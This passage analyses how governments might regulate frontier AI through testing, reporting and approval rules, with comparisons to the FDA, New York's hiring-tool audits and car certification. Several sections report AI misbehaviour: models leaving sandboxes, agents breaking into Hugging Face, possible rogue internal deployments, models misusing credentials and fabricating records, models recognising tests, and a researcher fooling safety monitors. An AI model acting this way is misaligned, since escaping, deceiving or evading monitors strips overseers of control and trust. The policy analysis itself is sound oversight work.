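Updates can also make test results out of date. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out within about five months, and the share of scenarios in which they went outside the sandbox fell from 39% to 21% and then 3.1%. A regulator who relied on the June figure in November would have greatly overestimated how often the model did this. But the model also became more capable. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding software flaws.

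Safeguards can get worse from one version of a model to the next. When OpenAI tested again, it found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted what they refuse, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

New tools can have the same effect without any change to the model. Once Model A is on sale, a customer can connect it to better hacking software or run a hundred copies together. After a year, anyone will also be able to use the refinements published in that time, like those of Wei and colleagues.

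### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a test required only before release could have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Companies generally use their models internally before selling them. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue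 deployments to become much more plausible within months, and all four companies have since had time to build stronger models.

Companies do some of their internal supervision after the fact. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review comes roughly 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), which describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. The researchers warn that a new model may reach staff before testing is complete or before anyone has built suitable monitors for it. In the companies' public documents, they found a role that can approve temporary use before an audit ends, but no role responsible for withdrawing that approval.

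### What this means for each kind of rule

These weaknesses matter most when a rule sets a pass mark. Under China's 90% mark, a developer wants its model to answer as well as possible, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation it wants a low score, which it can get by using poor prompts, too few attempts or an old version of the model. A rule that approves Model A for scoring below 20 would reward careless testing unless the regulator also set a minimum level of testing effort.

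An approval requirement could handle this by treating the two results differently. A confirmed dangerous ability would be enough to stop or restrict a release. A low score would permit release of only the version tested, for a limited time, and only if the testers could show that they would probably have found a dangerous ability if the model had one. Regulators can measure this by giving testers a model in which its makers have deliberately hidden an ability and counting how often the testers find it. The results would replace the guesses in the first column of the table on weak and thorough tests.

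A testing duty can continue after launch, as it does under the EU's Code, but it is hard to prove that a developer tried as hard as a realistic attacker would. Under a reporting duty, companies could disclose the tested version, the testers' access, the number of attempts and the threshold on one page. California's law lets each company decide how much of this to include in its summary.

In a voluntary scheme no permission depends on the score, so developers have less reason to keep it low, and testers can publish uncertain results as uncertain. Officials need to be just as careful when they read those results. Telling ministers that a model "passed" implies that the testers guaranteed it was safe, when they only failed to find a problem.

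### What testers propose instead

OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of its models during training and real use, and with automated auditors that use a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour. The auditors change a task, see how the model responds and adapt their next attempt, which makes them harder to anticipate than a fixed list of questions. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

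The company also compares models by having them continue the same real conversations, with personal details removed, because this material looks less like a test. When the task involves tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and mistakes in the simulation can still reveal to the tested model that it is being tested.

METR wants to assess companies rather than individual models. Its staff would periodically examine all of a company's strongest models, including internal ones, along with how employees use them and the systems that monitor them. This avoids having to decide which version of a model a result applies to, and it covers models that outsiders will never use. It also requires far more access than most testers have. For one part of METR's first assessment, a researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled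 the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

METR has also called for companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Investigators would try to establish why a model misbehaved and how its training contributed. Their findings would help testers plan the next round of tests more than another set of scores would.

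Monitoring after release can also miss problems. Rare failures may go unnoticed for a long time, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests prevents anyone from seeing how the model would have answered them. If a developer has published the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it.

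## Choosing between a legal requirement and a voluntary scheme

Tests miss problems, so no testing rule can guarantee that a released model is safe. Governments still have to decide whether to rely on voluntary agreements or require testing by law, and whether officials should be able to stop a release. There is little evidence from frontier models on these choices so far, but compulsory checks on medical software, hiring tools and cars have a longer record.

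### How approval regulation works

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that recounts this history, proposes a similar rule for AI.

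*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for rules that require a company to get official approval before selling a product, and sometimes before developing it. These rules also push companies to share information. A developer knows far more about its product than officials do, and it earns nothing from the product until it has shared enough to persuade them to approve it.

The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug and didn't let it demand proof that the drug worked. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials. The AI bills now before Congress differ on whether a model could go on sale if officials were slow to answer.

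*Certified Safe* adapts the procedure that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new aircraft. Before training a very large model, a developer would need permission based on its forecasts of the model's abilities and its plans to protect the weights. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. Officials would verify the results and then set conditions for the model's release. Checks before training would help to prevent theft and harm from internal use, which can both happen before a check at release.

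The hardest part is listing the requirements a model must meet. Engineers know what loads a wing must bear, but nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 paper on this difficulty, *An FDA for AI?* by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, which examines the pitfalls and plausibility of approval for frontier models.

The aviation record is also less reassuring than the report suggests. The report's count of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 leaves out the 346 people who died when Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the model after letting Boeing's own staff do much of the checking.

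Delay also has a cost. Suppose a one-month review of Model A, the invented model that is good at hacking, costs its customers $200 million in lost benefits, and that the model might cause a $10 billion disaster. If testers would find the danger 60% of the time and officials would then stop the release, the review is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is above about 3.3%, since 0.033 × 0.6 × $10 billion is roughly $200 million. That break-even point falls to 2.1% if testers would find the danger 95% of the time, and rises to 10% if they would find it 20% of the time. A government with weak testers has a much weaker case for requiring approval, and the case is weaker still if a rival's model would cause the same disaster anyway.

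### Arguments for requiring tests

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for legal requirements in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought self-regulation would probably not be enough, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse, and models spread quickly once they are leaked, stolen or copied.

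"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) describes three levels of enforcement. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, an authority could punish companies that broke safety standards, or the government could require a licence to release a model and perhaps to develop one. The paper reserves licences for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It suggests that licensing the models available then might be excessive. The evidence of possible harm is much stronger now that models have broken into other organisations' systems.

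A legal requirement covers companies that would never volunteer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. In an Associated Press story, Nat Purser of the institute says that "it's harder to conduct oversight" as models become more powerful. Outside checks of company pledges support the argument for wider coverage, since several companies name no outside testers. But some of those companies are Chinese, and an American law would reach them only if they did business in the United States.

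Requirements also put competitors on equal terms. If some companies spend a month on tests and others don't, the careful ones reach the market later. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. A common rule removes the disadvantage of testing carefully, but only among the companies it covers. The Associated Press notes that President Trump resists anything that could hold back an industry he considers critical to global competition.

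*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several kinds of AI governance on six measures. It rates voluntary commitments as failing on four and the FDA's oversight of AI as failing on none, though such ratings depend heavily on judgement. The paper, published in April, also says that no institution can make a frontier laboratory change, delay or withdraw a release. The export controls on Anthropic's models two months later showed that this claim was too strong, though Congress had not designed the export law to stop model releases. If a government is going to stop releases anyway, a statute with criteria and a right of appeal would be better for everyone.

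### Arguments for voluntary schemes

Voluntary schemes start sooner than legal requirements. British officials were testing models within months of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until two years later.

Companies may also share more when nothing they reveal can lead to a fine, as OpenAI has with details of its monitoring. Officials can test with secret material under a voluntary scheme, but they can also protect secrets when the law requires testing. *Certified Safe* points out that the FAA sees manufacturers' designs and protects them from freedom of information requests, and that thieves don't regularly steal them. Candour is harder to get by law, because a company that fears punishment may let its lawyers decide what to disclose.

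A better argument for waiting is that there is still more to learn. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could lock in immature methods or burden the wrong companies. Testing methods have changed a great deal since 2023, partly because models can now recognize when they are being tested.

A government can also learn while regulating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes doing this in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would need to submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they might need permission, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The first stage needs few staff and no agreed tests, so a lack of good tests is a poor reason to postpone it.

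### Whether voluntary schemes turn into obligations

Ropes & Gray warned clients in June 2026 that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable company would have. If every large competitor gives its models to government testers, a company that refused and then caused harm would have trouble explaining its refusal. It might also face informal pressure from officials long before any lawsuit.

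Recent history partly supports the claim. California now requires the safety frameworks that leading companies already published. But Britain still hasn't turned its testing agreements into law, and Australia returned to the idea of compulsory rules only after the Medicare breach. An incident seems more likely to push governments toward compulsory rules than years of voluntary cooperation are.

Companies tend to see hardening, where a voluntary scheme becomes mandatory, as a risk of taking part. But it can be useful to a legislature, because officials and companies work out the procedures before anyone faces a penalty. It is harmful when a scheme becomes mandatory without a law, because developers then have no way to appeal.

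### AI medical devices at the FDA

The FDA has checked AI products before sale for three decades. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the agency's public list held 1,614 of them in September 2026, none of which used generative AI.

| Route | Devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | That the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
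| De Novo | 40 | That a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | 21 | Clinical evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective |

About 96% of the AI-enabled devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on sale and usually requires no new clinical trial. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public documents for 903 devices. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, stated that they had done none for 218, and did not make clear whether they had done one for the other 180. Only 12 of the studies were described as randomised trials.

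Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials measured results that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or serious illness. The search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some trials. Even so, a doctor who buys one of these devices usually can't look up whether it helps patients.

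Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

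A later study makes that link look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But devices that combined software with hardware were recalled much more often (12.1%) than software alone (2.1%). After the researchers adjusted for such differences, their estimates of the risk with and without a study overlapped widely. More evidence before sale may well prevent recalls, but these figures don't prove it.

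The FDA has nevertheless kept its premarket review for four types of radiology software. On 17 September 2026 it refused a request from Harrison.ai, an Australian company, to partially exempt them (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*). Under the proposal, companies with a similar product already cleared would have skipped or simplified the 510(k) review and promised to monitor their software, disclose information and train users. The FDA replied that nobody had shown the review to be unnecessary.

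The agency may be more flexible about generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that in an August discussion paper the agency considered accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring. Because nobody can test every question and answer, the agency suggested assessing such products somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. A company would test its product's clinical knowledge, safe behaviour and communication, then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions.

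Only part of this experience applies to frontier models. Testers can check whether a radiology tool finds tumours, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test. However, when equivalence rules require each product only to resemble the previous one, companies can build a long chain of approvals on one weak study. The same could happen with the reference models in the EU's Code of Practice.

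The FDA's paper also lists as a risk that manufacturers have a limited view into other companies' foundation models. A hospital tool built on another company's model would therefore be easier to approve if somebody had already tested that model.

### Whether approval protects established companies

Critics of licensing often say it shuts out newcomers, and its supporters partly agree. *Certified Safe* concedes that its process could be too burdensome for small or new firms, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help them comply.

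Small companies have done well at getting AI medical devices authorised by the FDA. A study described in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) found that 502 of the 740 companies on the FDA's list had a single authorised device, while 13 companies held about 17% of the devices. But nearly all these companies took the light 510(k) route, and the list leaves out companies that gave up, so the figures are weak evidence that a small developer could get through a full review.

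For frontier models, the cost of testing would not be the main barrier. If a tester costs $250,000 a year, a full test taking 20 person-months would cost about $420,000, less than half a percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Waiting for approval would hurt small companies more. Google could rely on income from its other products during a three-month delay, but a start-up with one model and dwindling cash might not survive. Deadlines for officials would therefore help newcomers more than subsidised tests would, though releasing models automatically when a deadline passes would repeat the weakness of the 1938 drug law.

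Voluntary schemes can favour established companies too. Ropes & Gray warns that the "trusted partners" under the June 2026 order could become a tier of companies with preferential access.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year and the results are public. Employers must also notify candidates.

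For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for these documents and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer largely decides for itself whether its own tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

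New York City's officials weren't much better at finding breaches of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called their enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements.

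A published audit can also hide the bias it is supposed to reveal. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. Each group is half as likely as the other to pass for one of the jobs, but the merged rate is 90 of 200 for both, so the tool looks fair.

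The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Illinois's vague standards for auditors of frontier developers create a similar risk.

Finding the covered companies is less of a problem for AI rules than for New York's law, because frontier developers are few and well known, and a compute threshold leaves them less discretion than a phrase like "substantially assists". A rule based on a model's abilities would give developers that discretion again, unless officials measured those abilities. AI rules should copy one feature of New York's law, its publication requirement, which let students with no special access discover how little employers had published.

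### Cars in the United States and Europe

Under a 1966 US law, federal regulators write detailed safety standards for cars, such as limits on the forces on a dummy in a crash test. Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards and then start selling them. Officials later buy and test some of the cars, and they can order a recall. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale, after tests by an authorised laboratory, and the approval is valid in every member state.

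Road deaths per inhabitant are more than twice as high in the United States as in the EU. But Americans drive much further, and on different roads, so the gap is weak evidence of which certification system works better.

The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is more informative. Software in about 11 million diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European authorities had approved the cars, as had American regulators, who require a certificate before sale for emissions but not for safety. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring exhaust on the road. The EU kept prior approval but later gave the Commission power to check cars already on sale and to fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

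Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, prior approval gives weak protection against a product that behaves differently during official tests, and the remedy is to test it again, unannounced, in normal use. AI regulators can do this cheaply because they can buy access to a model as any customer would.

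American self-certification of cars also depends on precise standards, which frontier AI doesn't have. California's reliance on developers' own frameworks is like letting a car maker choose the crash test as well as run it. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, much faster than a car recall, but it can't recall downloaded weights. Even a country that otherwise relies on checks after sale should therefore check open-weight models before release.

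### Matching the rule to the government

A legislature also has to consider whether an approval requirement would survive in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a requirement would be constitutional in the United States, citing federal agencies' existing approval powers over aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. Developers would probably reply that publishing a model's weights is speech. A rule limited to measured abilities such as hacking would be easier to defend than a general power over models' output.

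A government could also combine the four arrangements. It could require every frontier developer to test and report, keep a voluntary programme for classified work, and demand approval only where a release would be irreversible or testing had already found an ability that could cause severe harm. That would keep the approval queue short and assign the scarce testers to the releases where a mistake would be hardest to undo. The table lists the advantages of each arrangement, using the rough staffing estimates for 25 releases a year.

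| | Reporting duty | Testing duty | Approval requirement | Voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Best for learning what companies already do and letting outsiders check it | Best for making reluctant developers test, if officials can accept a release before they have seen the results | Best for preventing harm that nobody could reverse, such as the release of dangerous open weights | Best for starting quickly, testing with secret material and improving the tests |
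| **Capacity** | Needs only a few people to read reports and pursue missing ones | Needs about 3 people to check developers' own tests, or 13 if updates count too | Worth choosing only with about 42 skilled testers, and nearer 100 to avoid queues | Works with any number, because officials can choose which models to test |
| **Legal power** | Needs a modest statute, which a state can pass, and fines that matter to large companies | Needs a statute, access to the model and power to act after release | Needs a statute with criteria, deadlines and appeals, and a way to keep unapproved models off the market | Needs no new law, but officials can't compel access or stop a release |
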